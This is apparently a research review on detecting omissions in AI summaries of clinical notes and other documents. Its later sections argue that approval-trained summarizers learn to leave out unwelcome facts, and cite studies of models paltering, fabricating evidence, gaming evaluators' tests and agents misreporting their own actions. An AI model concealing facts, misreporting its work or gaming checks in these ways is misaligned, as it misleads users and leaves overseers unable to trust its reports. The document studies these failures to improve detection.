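Averaging the verdicts into a coverage score and flagging the lowest-scoring notes is a poor way to detect omissions. In the full pipeline, sound notes averaged 0.953 and notes with an omission averaged 0.929. With about 38 facts on the list, omitting one lowers a note's score by only about 2.6 percentage points. Sound notes also lack a few of the listed facts, and the number varies from note to note, so many sound notes score lower than notes with a serious omission.

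Fox and colleagues instead flag a note if any critical fact is absent. This rule would pass Summary A of the bridge memo and flag Summary B, whereas averaging over all eight facts gives both the same score. On the 131 held-out pairs, the rule caught 20.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.1% of the sound ones. Averaging the same verdicts caught only 7.6% of the notes with omissions when the threshold was set to give the same false-alarm rate.

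On the full benchmark, the rule caught 72 of 293 notes with omissions (24.6%) and wrongly flagged 3 of 112 sound notes (2.7%). When the missing fact was critical, it caught 39.7%. The researchers devised the rule after seeing the verdicts on the held-out notes, which could have inflated its results, but it caught 27.8% of the omissions they had not used to devise it.

For the hospital with 1,000 notes, 154 of which have an important omission, these rates would produce about 38 correct flags and 23 false ones. A clinician who reread the flagged notes would find an important omission in about 62% of them, compared with 19% of those flagged by the best ordinary judge. The other 116 incomplete notes would not be flagged.

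The rule depends heavily on the severity grades. Extending it to supporting facts raised detection to 59.0%, but it then flagged 35.7% of sound notes, because good notes often omit such facts. The grades also seem somewhat too high. Without seeing the model's grades, a physician co-author graded ten of the facts that had triggered the rule and called only one critical. After reading the model's reasons, the physician accepted six as critical. All ten were at least supporting, so the flags pointed to facts worth recording, though not always urgent ones.

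A single prompt can follow much the same procedure. When Fox and colleagues let the model reason while using the list-and-check prompt from their first automatic search, its paired discrimination rose from 0.546 to 0.669. Nearly every sound note also scored a perfect 10, so any lower score could serve as a warning. The majority verdict of three runs flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the sound ones. At the hospital, that would mean about 57 correct flags and 52 false ones.

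The single prompt detects more omissions, but the pipeline raises fewer false alarms. The pipeline's flags also include the missing fact, its severity and a quotation from the transcript, so a clinician can check whether the note records, for example, a patient's allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin. The single prompt's warning, as Fox and colleagues used it, is only a score below 10, so the clinician has to reread the whole note.

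One run of the single prompt costs an estimated 5 cents per note, but the 36.9% figure requires three runs, so the fair comparison with the full pipeline is about 14 cents against 45 cents. One run caught slightly more omissions (38.6% to 41.0%) but wrongly flagged up to 9.8% of the sound notes. The full pipeline's cost also falls to about 14 cents per note when a service checks around four notes against each transcript, because the pipeline makes the list only once.

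The full pipeline is also poor at detecting added or altered content, because a coverage score hardly changes when someone adds a false statement to a note. Its paired discrimination on this content was only 0.661, lower than that of all eight ordinary judges, while the single prompt scored 0.978. A hospital using the pipeline would have to run a faithfulness check as well.

These figures come from a GPT model. With a Gemini model as the checker, the pipeline's rule caught 22.1% of the omissions on the held-out notes, while an ordinary Gemini judge caught 16.5% at the same false-alarm rate of 2.1%. The pipeline's advantage may therefore shrink as ordinary judges improve.

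### Does the benchmark favour the method?

The pipeline begins by listing the transcript's facts, as Fox and colleagues did when they built their benchmark, and Claude Opus 5 made the lists for both. The missing fact is therefore likely to be one that the pipeline would list, which could make the pipeline look better than it is.

They reply that the simple checker did equally well with different prompts and with another model extracting the facts. That largely answers the worry about the shared model, but not the one about the shared approach, because the simple checker also lists facts from the transcript. A real omission may be harder to list, as when a note includes every symptom but leaves out the order in which they began.

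The researchers also asked the physician author to review ten notes on which the full pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed. Without knowing which system had made which judgment, the physician sided with the pipeline every time. But in six of the ten cases the pipeline had identified the fact that the researchers had deleted, so the physician was mostly confirming that the deletion had worked. In two others, the ordinary judge may have flagged a different problem that the physician was not asked about. The review shows that the ordinary judge's misses were serious. In all three of its runs, it passed one note that lacked the clindamycin allergy and another that lacked an examination finding typical of an inflamed gallbladder.

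The best evidence against circularity comes from 87 real scribe notes, each with an unplanted omission that the researchers had verified in a separate audit. The pipeline flagged 45 of the notes, and in 34 of them it named a fact that matched the audit's finding, judged by the words the two descriptions shared. This evidence is not fully independent either, since Claude Opus 5 also searched for omissions during the audit and may miss the same ones in both roles.

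### Facts that the note states twice

Neither method can reliably detect omissions with restatement traces, where a second full mention of the deleted fact survives. The pipeline's rule flagged none of the 57 notes of this kind, and the single prompt flagged four (7.0%), about the same as its false-alarm rate.

Missing a deletion may not be a failure if the fact still appears elsewhere in the note, because a checker that looks for the fact anywhere in the note should find it. But many readers go straight to the section they need. In 55 of the 61 pairs of this type that the researchers built, the surviving mention was under a different heading, so a clinician who looked for an examination finding under "Examination" would not see it. In 37 of the 61, it was in the part of the note that covers the diagnosis and plan, where someone reading the whole note would probably find it. Fox and colleagues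 suggest checking coverage section by section, but they have not tested this.

### Thresholds on real notes

Fox and colleagues also ran three of their detectors, with unchanged rules, on 261 notes from the commercial scribes. The audit had verified an omission in 87 of these notes and found no problem in the other 174.

| Detector | Benchmark: omissions caught | Benchmark: sound notes flagged | Real notes: omissions caught | Real notes: other notes flagged |
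|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary judge | 8.3% | 6.5% | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Full pipeline, critical-fact rule | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single prompt with reasoning | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |

All three flagged more notes of both kinds, because real notes are missing more facts than the benchmark's repaired ones. Some of the flags in the last column may also be correct, since many omissions did not meet the audit's strict standard.

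The single prompt's rule relies on sound notes scoring exactly 10, but only 55.8% of the 174 notes did. When the researchers lowered the threshold to flag only scores below 8, the prompt caught 32.2% of the omissions and flagged 5.2% of the other notes. They chose this threshold on the same notes they used to test it, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones. With the original threshold, the share of other notes flagged ranged from 30% to 71% across the three scribes. A hospital would therefore need its own checked notes, preferably for each product, to set a threshold.

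### CARE

CARE, a tool from Bedi and colleagues, shows the reviewer which source sentences are probably important and missing from the summary. It sets its thresholds on local examples from the start so that, on average, it misses no more than a chosen share of the omissions.

The language model GPT-5-mini rates each source sentence for importance and for how well the summary covers it, five times each. CARE averages the ratings on a scale from 0 to 1 and shows a sentence if its importance is at least τ and its non-coverage (1 minus coverage) is at least γ. In the bridge memo, the sentence about the crack would rate high on importance, and Summary B does not cover it, so CARE should show it. CARE should leave out the sentence about the handrail because its importance should fall below τ.

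To choose τ and γ, CARE needs documents with labelled omissions. For each document it calculates:

loss = omissions that CARE does not show ÷ all omissions

The loss is 0 if the document has no omissions. Bedi and colleagues set a target of 15% for the average loss. CARE tests 441 pairs of thresholds in a fixed order, from the most permissive to the strictest. For each pair, it checks whether the labelled documents provide strong enough evidence that the average loss on similar documents is 15% or less. It stops at the first pair that fails and, of those that passed, uses the one that shows the fewest sentences. This gives 95% confidence that the average loss is 15% or less, provided that new documents resemble the labelled ones.

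The procedure needs at least 19 labelled documents. If the true average loss were above 15%, the chance of a document having no loss would be below 0.85, so the chance of *n* in a row having none would be below 0.85 to the power *n*. This bound first falls below 5% when *n* is 19.

CARE has to set its importance and coverage thresholds together, because each added condition hides some sentences and a few of those are real omissions. When Bedi and colleagues set the importance threshold first and then added a coverage threshold without testing the combination, the average loss rose to between 18.8% and 49.8%, above the target on all five collections.

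With joint thresholds, the average loss stayed between 2.0% and 10.4%, but the reviewer often had a great deal to read:

| Documents | Omissions, share of source sentences | Source sentences shown | Omissions recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray findings | 9.3% | 26.4% | 90.4% |
| Consultations | 11.4% | 29.3% | 88.7% |
| Notes from hospital stays | 48.6% | 62.0% | 89.5% |
| Sets of notes for discharge summaries | 61.0% | 65.7% | 90.9% |
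| Biomedical articles | 43.5% | 72.2% | 92.1% |

Much of the reading that CARE requires on long documents is due to GPT-5 labelling so many sentences as omissions. If 61% of the sentences count as omissions, even a perfect detector would have to show about 55% of the source to recover 90.9% of them. CARE showed 65.7%. For consultations, a perfect detector would need to show only about 10%, and roughly two out of three sentences that CARE showed were not labelled omissions. For the discharge notes, the reviewer would get an average of 236 sentences, about 19% of which repeat something already shown, so it might be as quick to read the source.

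The guarantee also has limits. It weights all omissions equally, so a missing allergy counts the same as any other missing sentence. It holds only on average across documents, and CARE still failed to show at least one omission in 56% to 94% of the long ones. Finally, it is based on GPT-5's labels. When two clinicians labelled 15 consultations, the average loss was 6.7% using one clinician's labels and 21.0%, above the target, using the other's.

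Bedi and colleagues had three clinicians review summaries of consultations and hospital stays, 37 times with the CARE tool and 38 times without it. Without CARE, the clinicians found 50.4% of the labelled omissions. With CARE, 79.0% were highlighted by the clinician, the tool or both. A review took about 11 minutes in both cases.

That increase overstates the benefit, because an omission counts as found if CARE highlighted it, even if the clinician ignored it. The share that clinicians highlighted themselves rose only from 50.4% to 60.3%, which could be due to chance. In an automatic check of the edited summaries, omissions had fallen by similar amounts with and without CARE. CARE's highlights alone included 56.7% of the omissions, a much smaller share than in the main tests on the same two kinds of document, so the study may not show how people would cope with the much longer lists in the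 table.

### COVERAGE-TRACE

Fact-by-fact checkers and CARE use a language model to judge whether the summary contains a given piece of information. COVERAGE-TRACE, a method by Karkehabadi and colleagues, instead changes one fact in the source and checks whether a model then assigns the summary a lower probability.

Suppose the memo's weight limit changes from 10 tonnes to 20. Summary A says 10 tonnes, so a model that has just read the altered memo should find its wording less likely than before. Summary B does not mention the limit, so its probability should barely change. The model writes nothing. It only calculates how probable each word of the finished summary is, given the source and the words before it:

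drop = average log-probability of the summary's words given the original source − the same average given the altered source

A small drop suggests that the summary omits the fact. The method averages the drop over up to three replacements, so one odd replacement matters less.

The test used the 80 pairs of meeting summaries from the researchers' dataset. In one pair, the full summary says that "nearly three quarters" of primary schools were doing well, and the incomplete one says only "a large share". AUROC was between 0.764 and 0.825 with four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The best alternative, a small model that checks whether the summary entails the fact, reached 0.640. The researchers built simplified versions of several alternatives, and none of the alternatives used a frontier model, which might do well if asked directly whether the summary says "three quarters".

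Karkehabadi and colleagues also checked that the drop depends on the right fact. Replacements taken from other examples cut AUROC to 0.533–0.553, close to chance. Deleting the fact from the source worked about as well as replacing it once, and deleting an unrelated passage had no effect.

The method may respond to wording rather than meaning. If the source says "10-tonne" and the summary repeats it, almost any change to that word in the source makes the summary less likely, even one that keeps the meaning. To correct for this, the researchers reworded each fact without changing its meaning, measured the resulting drop in the summary's likelihood and subtracted it. AUROC fell from between 0.713 and 0.779 with a single replacement to between 0.591 and 0.624. Much of the signal seems to come from shared words, so the method could mistake a reworded fact for a missing one, which is a problem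 because good summaries reword a lot.

It also needs someone to name the fact to test, so it cannot find an omission that nobody has thought of. An extraction step like Fox and colleagues' could supply a list of facts, but the checker could then ask a model about each one instead.

### Comparing word embeddings

Oukelmoun and colleagues wanted a detector that a French hospital could run on its own computers, because privacy rules often prevent it from sending records to outside services. Their method, EmbedKDECheck, uses a small embedding model instead of a large language model. The embedding model, trained partly on hospital text, places each word of the report and the summary in a space where words with related meanings are close together. The method then estimates how densely the summary's words fill each region of that space.

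If a word in the report has almost no summary words near it, it probably concerns something the summary does not discuss. For example, if a report says that a patient had part of the liver removed and no infection afterwards, and the summary says only that the patient had surgery, "infection" should be far from all the summary's words. The most isolated word in the report determines the summary's score and also shows the reader which topic may be missing.

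On a held-out fifth of the invented French reports, the method had a recall of 0.88 and a precision of 0.93, for an F1 score of 0.91. Since half of the summaries had omissions, these scores mean it wrongly flagged about 7% of the complete ones. Two methods that asked GPT-4 about omissions had an F1 score of 0.80. Their recall was near-perfect, but they flagged so many complete summaries that their precision was only 0.68.

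These results look much better than the pipeline's, but the task was much easier because the incomplete summaries lacked whole topics. When Karkehabadi and colleagues built an English version and tested it on their meeting summaries, each missing only one detail, its AUROC was 0.501, no better than chance. This does not show that the French detector would fail, because their version was not the original and was not built for meetings. But the design is evidently weak on small omissions. It does not measure importance, so the handrail in the bridge memo could raise Summary A's score as much as the girder raises Summary B's. It would also probably miss a changed number, because "10" and "20" tend to have similar embeddings.

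### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What it needs | What the reviewer gets | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pipeline of Fox and colleagues | Several model calls, about 45 cents per note, and a severity rubric | The missing fact, its severity and a quotation | About three quarters of the planted omissions |
| Single prompt with reasoning | One to three model calls, and checked local notes to set the threshold | A score that means "reread this note" | Nearly two thirds of the planted omissions |
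| CARE | Ten ratings of every source sentence, and at least 19 labelled documents | A list of source sentences, often more than half of the source | About one labelled omission in ten |
| COVERAGE-TRACE | A named fact, and a model that reports the probability of a given text | A score for that fact | Facts that nobody names; reworded facts may look missing |
| EmbedKDECheck | An ordinary computer, and labelled summaries to set the threshold | A score and the most isolated words | Probably single details |

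The table's figures for CARE and the pipeline measure different things, so they don't show that CARE misses far fewer omissions. CARE's recall of about 90% is the share of all omitted sentences that it shows, with no limit on how many sentences it can show. The pipeline's 24.6% is the share of incomplete notes that it flags while leaving 97.3% of complete notes unflagged. CARE has no comparable false-alarm rate because it gives the reviewer a list of sentences to read instead of deciding which summaries need review. For a typical consultation, that list has about 15 sentences, roughly five of them labelled omissions.

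The omissions also differ. Bedi and colleagues counted every sentence that GPT-5 judged the summary should have covered, about six per consultation, while Fox and colleagues deleted a single fact from each note. If CARE misses one of six omissions, its recall for that document falls by a sixth, whereas the pipeline's recall for a note is zero if it misses the one deleted fact.

The pipeline would also look much more sensitive if it reported everything it found absent, but under that rule the two-stage version flagged 72.3% of the sound notes. Hospital staff who can check every summary against its source could use long lists like CARE's to guide them. Staff with time to check only a few notes need the pipeline's short list, even though it will leave out most incomplete notes.

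## Why would a summarizer that seeks approval err by leaving things out?

In most of the detection tests, the omissions were accidents or deliberate deletions by researchers. A summarizer can also learn to leave out certain facts because people rate its summaries higher without them. An approval-seeking summarizer is one whose training or incentives reward summaries that people rate highly, whether or not the summaries serve them. Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the first model learns to write answers that the second scores highly.

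Raters dislike falsehoods and may dislike bad news, but they can object only to the falsehoods and omissions they notice. If they notice omissions least, a summarizer trained on their ratings should make most of its errors by leaving things out.

### Three ways to handle an unwelcome fact

Suppose a haulage company wants to send a 15-tonne truck over the bridge, and its dispatcher, who hopes to read that the truck can cross, rates the summaries of the inspection memo. The summarizer can report the 10-tonne limit (Summary A), omit it (Summary B), or falsely give it as 20 tonnes (Summary C).

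To compare the three options with invented numbers, suppose that reporting the limit disappoints the dispatcher and always loses the summarizer 1 point of approval. Stating a falsehood or leaving the limit out loses 10 points, but only if the dispatcher notices. The dispatcher notices a false statement 40% of the time, because a stated figure is easy to look up, and a missing fact 5% of the time.

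| What the summary does | Chance that it costs approval | Cost in points | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the limit | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Gives a false limit | 40% | 10 | 4 |
| Leaves out the limit | 5% | 10 | 0.5 |

Omission is the cheapest option and falsification the most expensive. Omission stays cheaper than honest reporting until the dispatcher notices more than 10% of missing facts, because 10% of 10 points is 1 point. In general:

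break-even rate = cost of reporting the fact ÷ cost of being caught omitting it

The result therefore depends on both how much raters dislike bad news and how often they notice omissions. If mentioning the limit lowered approval by only 0.2 points, the break-even rate would be 2%, and a summarizer whose dispatcher noticed 5% of missing facts would earn more approval by including the limit.

Better checking of what a summary states does not change the penalty for omission. If a faithfulness checker raised the chance of catching a false limit from 40% to 90%, the penalty for falsifying the limit would rise to 9 points, while the penalty for omitting it would stay at 0.5. Such a checker is a good defence against Summary C, but it gives a model that would otherwise have falsified the limit more reason to leave it out, much as models trained on faithfulness scores can learn to say less.

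Many raters compare two summaries instead of scoring one, which changes the incentive to omit in two ways. First, a comparison records only which summary won, so the 10-point penalty no longer counts for more than the 1-point disappointment. If the dispatcher always prefers the pleasanter summary unless they notice the gap, leaving out the weight limit wins more often than not as long as they notice less than half of the gaps. Second, when only one summary gives the weight limit, the dispatcher can see what the other lacks, so gaps become much easier to notice. This protection disappears once the model omits the limit so often that both summaries in a typical pair lack it, because the comparison then can't reward reporting it.

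A summarizer can learn to leave out bad news without calculating any of this or intending to deceive anyone. Early in training, it mentions the limit in some summaries and not in others, perhaps just because its wording varies. Training makes the kinds of summaries that get higher ratings more common. If summaries without the bad news are rated half a point higher on average, the model gradually stops mentioning bad news, and the omission may look like a sensible choice about what to include.

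*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) mathematically analyses RLHF in which the human evaluator sees only part of what happened. Someone who rates a summary without reading the source is in much the same position. In the paper's examples, an agent runs commands in a user's terminal while the evaluator sees only a log file. Training can favour an agent that keeps failures out of the log, so that the evaluator consistently overestimates how well the work went, which the paper calls "deceptive inflation". In one example, the agent hides bad luck and accepts a penalty to reveal good luck. Whether the agent benefits from hiding things depends partly on how likely the evaluator thinks it is to do so. The examples are deliberately simple, so they show that this behaviour can arise but not how often it does.

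### Why these omissions are harder to score than random ones

An omission leaves no text to check, and deciding whether it is an error requires judging how important the missing content was. If a summarizer seeks approval, its omissions also concentrate where raters do not look, because training discourages the ones that raters catch.

Suppose a summarizer leaves out 100 key facts over a large batch of summaries. Half are facts that raters often look for, such as dates and prices, and the raters notice 30% of these omissions. The other half are facts such as caveats and exceptions, and the raters notice 2% of those. They report 15 + 1 = 16 omissions. Training on their ratings then changes which facts the model drops, until all 100 omissions are caveats and exceptions. The raters now report 2 omissions, an eightfold improvement by their count, but the summaries still leave out 100 key facts.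 An evaluator who corrected for the raters' original 16% detection rate would estimate 2 ÷ 0.16 = 12.5 omissions instead of 100.

More labels from the same raters would not help. A detector trained on them would learn to flag missing dates and prices, and it would appear accurate when tested against the same raters' labels. Planted omissions only partly avoid the problem. Researchers choose what to delete without regard to what raters overlook, so a detector could do well on planted omissions and still miss the facts that a trained summarizer drops. Someone who lists the source's key facts before seeing any summary is more likely to include the dropped ones.

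In at least one other kind of work, computer programming, errors do move to where raters don't look. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied how people judge programs and found that evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers then trained a small programming model with a reward that imitated this checking, crediting any program that passed the two simplest available tests. The trained model wrote partly incorrect programs that still passed all the evaluators' tests, and made fewer of the common errors that people usually check for.

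### Do people blame omissions less than falsehoods?

The dispatcher in the example takes off 10 points for either offence, but people often judge harmful omissions less severely than harmful acts. In *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) asked 57 students to rate the morality of characters in short stories. In one, a woman sees a car accident and knows that a local man caused it, but doesn't want him punished. She either tells the police that the other driver was at fault or says nothing, and in both cases the police may fine the innocent driver. Her silence was rated as less bad than her lie by 39 students (68%), and none rated it as worse. In a second story, a tennis player either recommends a salad dressing that an opponent is allergic to or says nothing, and the opponent eats it. Here 37 students (65%) rated saying nothing as less bad than recommending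 the dressing.

Several students justified their ratings by saying that lying is wrong, and they did not count misleading someone by staying silent as lying. A summary that contains only true statements could benefit from the same leniency.

Uncertainty about motives seems to explain part of the difference. In a follow-up experiment, Spranca and colleagues made it clear that the character would have acted if silence had not been enough. Only 12 of the 35 students who recognized the intentions as equal still judged the omission less harshly. The follow-up also asked its questions differently, so the two results are not strictly comparable. Readers of a summary can hardly ever be sure of the motive for an omission, because every summary has to leave things out. A missing weight limit could be an oversight or a choice made to save space.

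The general finding has held up moderately well. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022) combined 21 samples from 13 articles and found that people judged harmful omissions more leniently than harmful actions, by 0.45 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77). The effect was stronger for judgements of morality and blame than for people's own decisions. There was some sign of publication bias, so the true effect may be smaller.

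People may also choose omissions because others punish them less, which is closer to the argument about summarizers. *The omission strategy* (DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban, 2011) tested this with an online game played for small sums. One player, the owner, had $1, and another, the taker, had 15 seconds to press a button and take either 10 or 90 cents of it. If the time ran out, the taker received 85 cents and the owner got nothing, so doing nothing was worse for both players than taking 90 cents. Even so, 28% of takers let the time run out, and 51% did when a third player could deduct up to 30 cents from them. In a second version, where the taker could also split the money evenly, adding the third player raised the share from 21% to 49%.

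Takers earned slightly more by doing nothing. The third players deducted an average of 20.8 cents when the taker took 90 cents and 14.4 cents when the taker let the time run out and got 85 cents, which left the taker with about 69.2 and 70.6 cents. When takers had to press a button to get the same 85 cents, the third players punished them more than for taking 90 cents, and only 15% of takers chose that option. Some takers in the main game may have needed more time to decide when someone could punish them, but that would not explain why the third players were more lenient when time ran out.

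The third players punished omission about 30% less than action, so a dispatcher like them in the bridge example would take off about 7 points for a missing limit instead of 10. The expected penalty for omission would then fall to 0.35 points, and the break-even rate would rise to about 14%.

The owners, who lost the money, did not share this leniency. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the omission 4.4 and taking 90 cents 4.6, a difference that could be due to chance. The third players rated them 4.3 and 5.5. A truck operator who gets a fine for crossing the bridge might resent Summary B as much as Summary C. But the people who rate summaries for training are often hired for the job and will never drive over the bridge. All these studies also concern people judging other people, and raters may hold a language model to a different standard.

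### What happens to models trained on approval?

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most relevant experiment on models. It tested shopping advice from two small open models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. The user wants a product with a particular feature, such as a high screen resolution, but can see only the prices of three products. The assistant may or may not have information about the feature. After training, more than 80% of the assistant's answers received the highest satisfaction rating, a 48% increase.

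One habit Liang and colleagues measured was paltering, which means misleading someone with true but selected statements. For example, an adviser might mention an investment fund's strong past returns and leave out its high risk. Paltering increased by 57.8% after the training, as judged by a language model. They also estimated how much each habit reduced the value of the user's purchase, with the other habits held constant. Paltering reduced it by 0.49 before the training and 0.89 after it, on the study's own scale. The harm from claims made without evidence hardly changed, at 0.58 before and 0.53 after. Paltering became the most harmful of the habits, as we would expect from the argument.

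However, outright false claims rose too. The table shows what Llama-3-8b told users about the cheapest product:

| What the assistant knew | Training | Said the product had the feature | Left it uncertain | Said it did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the feature | Before | 20.9% | 62.3% | 16.8% |
| | After | 84.5% | 9.7% | 5.8% |
| The product lacked the feature | Before | 11.8% | 26.3% | 61.9% |
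| | After | 67.9% | 6.3% | 25.8% |

When the product lacked the feature, the model left the matter open, the closest thing to an omission, much less often. It mostly switched to saying that the product had the feature. The simplest version of the argument predicts the opposite, but the result fits the arithmetic if users cannot check the claim. A shopper who sees only a price cannot spot a false claim before rating the answer. If the dispatcher never noticed false limits, Summary C would lose no points and Summary B would lose 0.5, and a reassuring figure might please the dispatcher more than no figure.

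The argument therefore gives reason to expect omission only where raters can check what a text says more easily than they can notice what it leaves out. This is usually true of summaries, because software can compare each claim with the source. But a rater with no access to the source and no checker is in the same position as the shopper, and a summarizer trained on that rater's approval could learn to make false claims.

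The shopping results come from old models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the effect was smaller elsewhere. Paltering increased by 7.9% on a broader set of 2,400 advice scenarios and by 4.1% on political questions. People also had trouble identifying these habits. Their agreement with each other was between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance, although the judge matched the majority opinion 70% to 90% of the time.

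Wen and colleagues found that approval can also rise without the work improving when raters have the source. Besides the programming test, they trained Llama-2-7B to answer questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens and to argue for its answers. Evaluators had the passage but only 3 minutes, too little time to read it all. The share of answers they approved rose by 9.4 percentage points after training with a reward learned from general human preferences, and by 6.0 points after training with a reward designed for the task. In the programming test, where evaluators had 10 minutes, approval rose by 14.3 points. Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases.

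The evaluators got worse at spotting wrong answers because those answers had become more convincing. After training with the reward designed for the task, the share of wrong answers to reading questions that they approved rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. With the general reward, it rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. Wen and colleagues found that the trained model defended its wrong answers partly by cherry-picking evidence from the passage, leaving out evidence against them. It also fabricated evidence, so in this experiment too, training on approval encouraged both omission and fabrication. The evaluators' time limit probably made the effect larger than it would be with careful readers, but many people rely on summaries because they have no time to read the source.

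### Evidence against the argument

Raters may mind unwelcome answers less than the argument assumes. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three large collections of human preferences between chatbot answers. They graded how far each answer agreed with the user, on a scale that places omitting a relevant concern between a neutral answer and an implicit endorsement. Then they subtracted the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was less agreeable from the share in which it was more agreeable:

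| Collection | Who chose | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Hired workers imagining themselves as users | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | People in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 points |

The preference for agreement was weak on average and often strongest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. In the bridge example, this would mean a small penalty for reporting and so a low break-even rate. But the preference varied widely between datasets. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Wen and colleagues' general reward came from Chatbot Arena data, so their model learned from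 raters who seem especially to prefer agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not study summaries, and people may react differently to an unwelcome fact in a memo than to a chatbot that disagrees with them.

Some raters also notice missing facts as often as false ones. Fox and colleagues cite a second study by Biro's team, published in 2025, in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients in which researchers had planted errors. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the factual errors. At those rates, omitting and falsifying would each lose 2.5 to 3.3 points in the bridge example, so reporting the limit, which loses 1 point, would be the best choice. The clinicians who tested CARE without its highlights found about half of the labelled omissions, also well above the break-even rate.

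These results are the strongest evidence against the argument, but they come from experts who were looking for errors in short or moderately long documents. The omissions were also planted, not produced by training on what physicians overlook. *For the record*, a review of AI tools for clinical notes, says instead that omissions may be particularly hard for clinicians to identify. Both could be right if omissions are harder to find in some documents than in others, but nobody seems to have compared the same reviewers on both kinds of document.

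Language-model judges are much closer to the dispatcher in the example. Leaving a fact out of a note raised the chance of a flag from Fox and colleagues' best ordinary judge by less than 2 percentage points. On the physician-labelled texts in MEDEC, the same judge caught 51.3% of the wrong statements at a false-alarm rate of 10%, so a wrong statement raised the chance of a flag by about 41 points. With a 10-point penalty per flag, a summarizer would lose about 0.2 points on average for an omission and 4.1 for a false statement, close to the invented 0.5 and 4. This is only a rough comparison, because the two sets of texts differ and the judge had no source document for MEDEC. Still, it suggests that the argument applies better to summarizers trained on the approval of model judges than to those trained on the approval of careful physicians.

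Developers can also ask raters to reward coverage. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) includes a prompt that asks a model to compare summaries of online posts on coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. A rater who took the coverage question seriously would mark down Summary B. But the prompt defines poor coverage as missing "several important pieces of information", so a summary that left out only the weight limit might not be marked down. A model judge that follows the prompt also has to notice the omission, and completeness instructions did little to help with that in Fox and colleagues' experiment.

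Raters' preference for longer answers also works against omission. Wen and colleagues cite earlier findings that people approve flawed answers if they are verbose, and that a model trained on votes from a question-and-answer site learned to write longer answers of lower quality. A summarizer trained on such ratings has more room for the weight limit, but it might fill that room with minor facts or mention the limit in the middle of a long paragraph, where the dispatcher is unlikely to see it. A key-fact check would give full credit for that mention, even though the dispatcher might be no better informed than with Summary B. Many summarization tasks also limit length, which removes the extra room.

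Finally, AI agents that mislead their users seem to do so mostly with false statements. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, gave nine models everyday tasks in simulated apps, such as returning a purchase or editing a playlist, and put them under pressure with obstacles such as a limit on queries or a message from someone claiming authority. A Gemini model then compared each agent's report to the user with the log of what it had done. It sorted 414 misleading reports by type:

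| Type | What the agent did | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Falsification | Made a claim that the log contradicts | 343 (83%) |
| Concealment | Left out a material fact it already knew | 69 (17%) |
| Equivocation | Used evasive wording about a known problem | 2 (less than 1%) |

In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro ran out of queries before deleting any emails but reported that it had deleted all the eligible ones. In a typical omission, Claude Sonnet 4.5 added songs to a playlist as requested, abandoned the removals after a message threatened its future use, and reported only the additions. The totals combine models that behaved very differently. The judge found no misleading reports from Claude Opus 5, but it labelled 24.8% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's reports misleading, and that model accounts for 90 of the 343 falsifications.

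There are two reasons not to take the ratio of five to one at face value. The users in this test see only the report, like the shopper who can't check a claim, and the argument also predicts falsification in that case. The judge may also have missed more concealments than false claims. If it caught every false claim but only one concealment in five, concealments and false claims would be about equally common, and Fox and colleagues' ordinary Gemini judge flagged only about a fifth of the notes with omissions. But the judge in *AgentDecept* first lists what the agent observed and what it disclosed, much like the fact-by-fact method that works better, so false statements were probably still more common, though by a smaller margin. The pressure in these tasks also differed from training on approval, and it is unclear which part of each model's training produced its habits.

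### How could researchers test this in summarizers?

Apparently nobody has trained a summarizer on people's ratings and measured which facts it stops reporting. The evidence comes from shopping assistants, question answering, programming and agents, which all differ from summarization in how easily a rater can check the result.

A direct test would start with several hundred documents like the bridge memo. Before any training, people who will not rate the summaries would list the key facts in each document. Each document would be summarized for two kinds of reader, one who would welcome a key fact and one who would not. The haulage company would dislike the weight limit, but a road-safety officer who has campaigned to keep heavy trucks off the bridge would be glad to read it. Both need to know it, so if the summarizer leaves it out for only one of them, the reason can't be that the limit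 is unimportant. All summaries would be the same length, because a change in length could hide or imitate a change in what the model reports.

The researchers would then train copies of one model with different rewards:

| Copy | What earns the reward | What the approval argument predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approval from raters who see only the summary | More false statements and more omissions |
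| 2 | Approval from raters who have the source and 3 minutes | Mostly omissions of unwelcome facts |
| 3 | Approval from raters who have the list of key facts | Little change in either |
| 4 | Correct decisions by someone who reads only the summary | Fewer omissions of facts that affect the decision |

For the fourth copy, a reader might have to decide from the summary whether a 15-tonne truck can cross. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) describes a summarizer, trained with a related reward, that condenses a model's unfinished reasoning so that a solver can continue from the summary. The training never scored summary quality directly, but quality improved substantially, and the summarizer learned to keep the information the solver still needed. A length penalty alone cut the median summary to 139 tokens, compared with 419 for the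 fully trained version, and made the solver much less accurate. A reward of this kind protects only the facts that the chosen decisions depend on, so the summary could still omit the handrail's paint.

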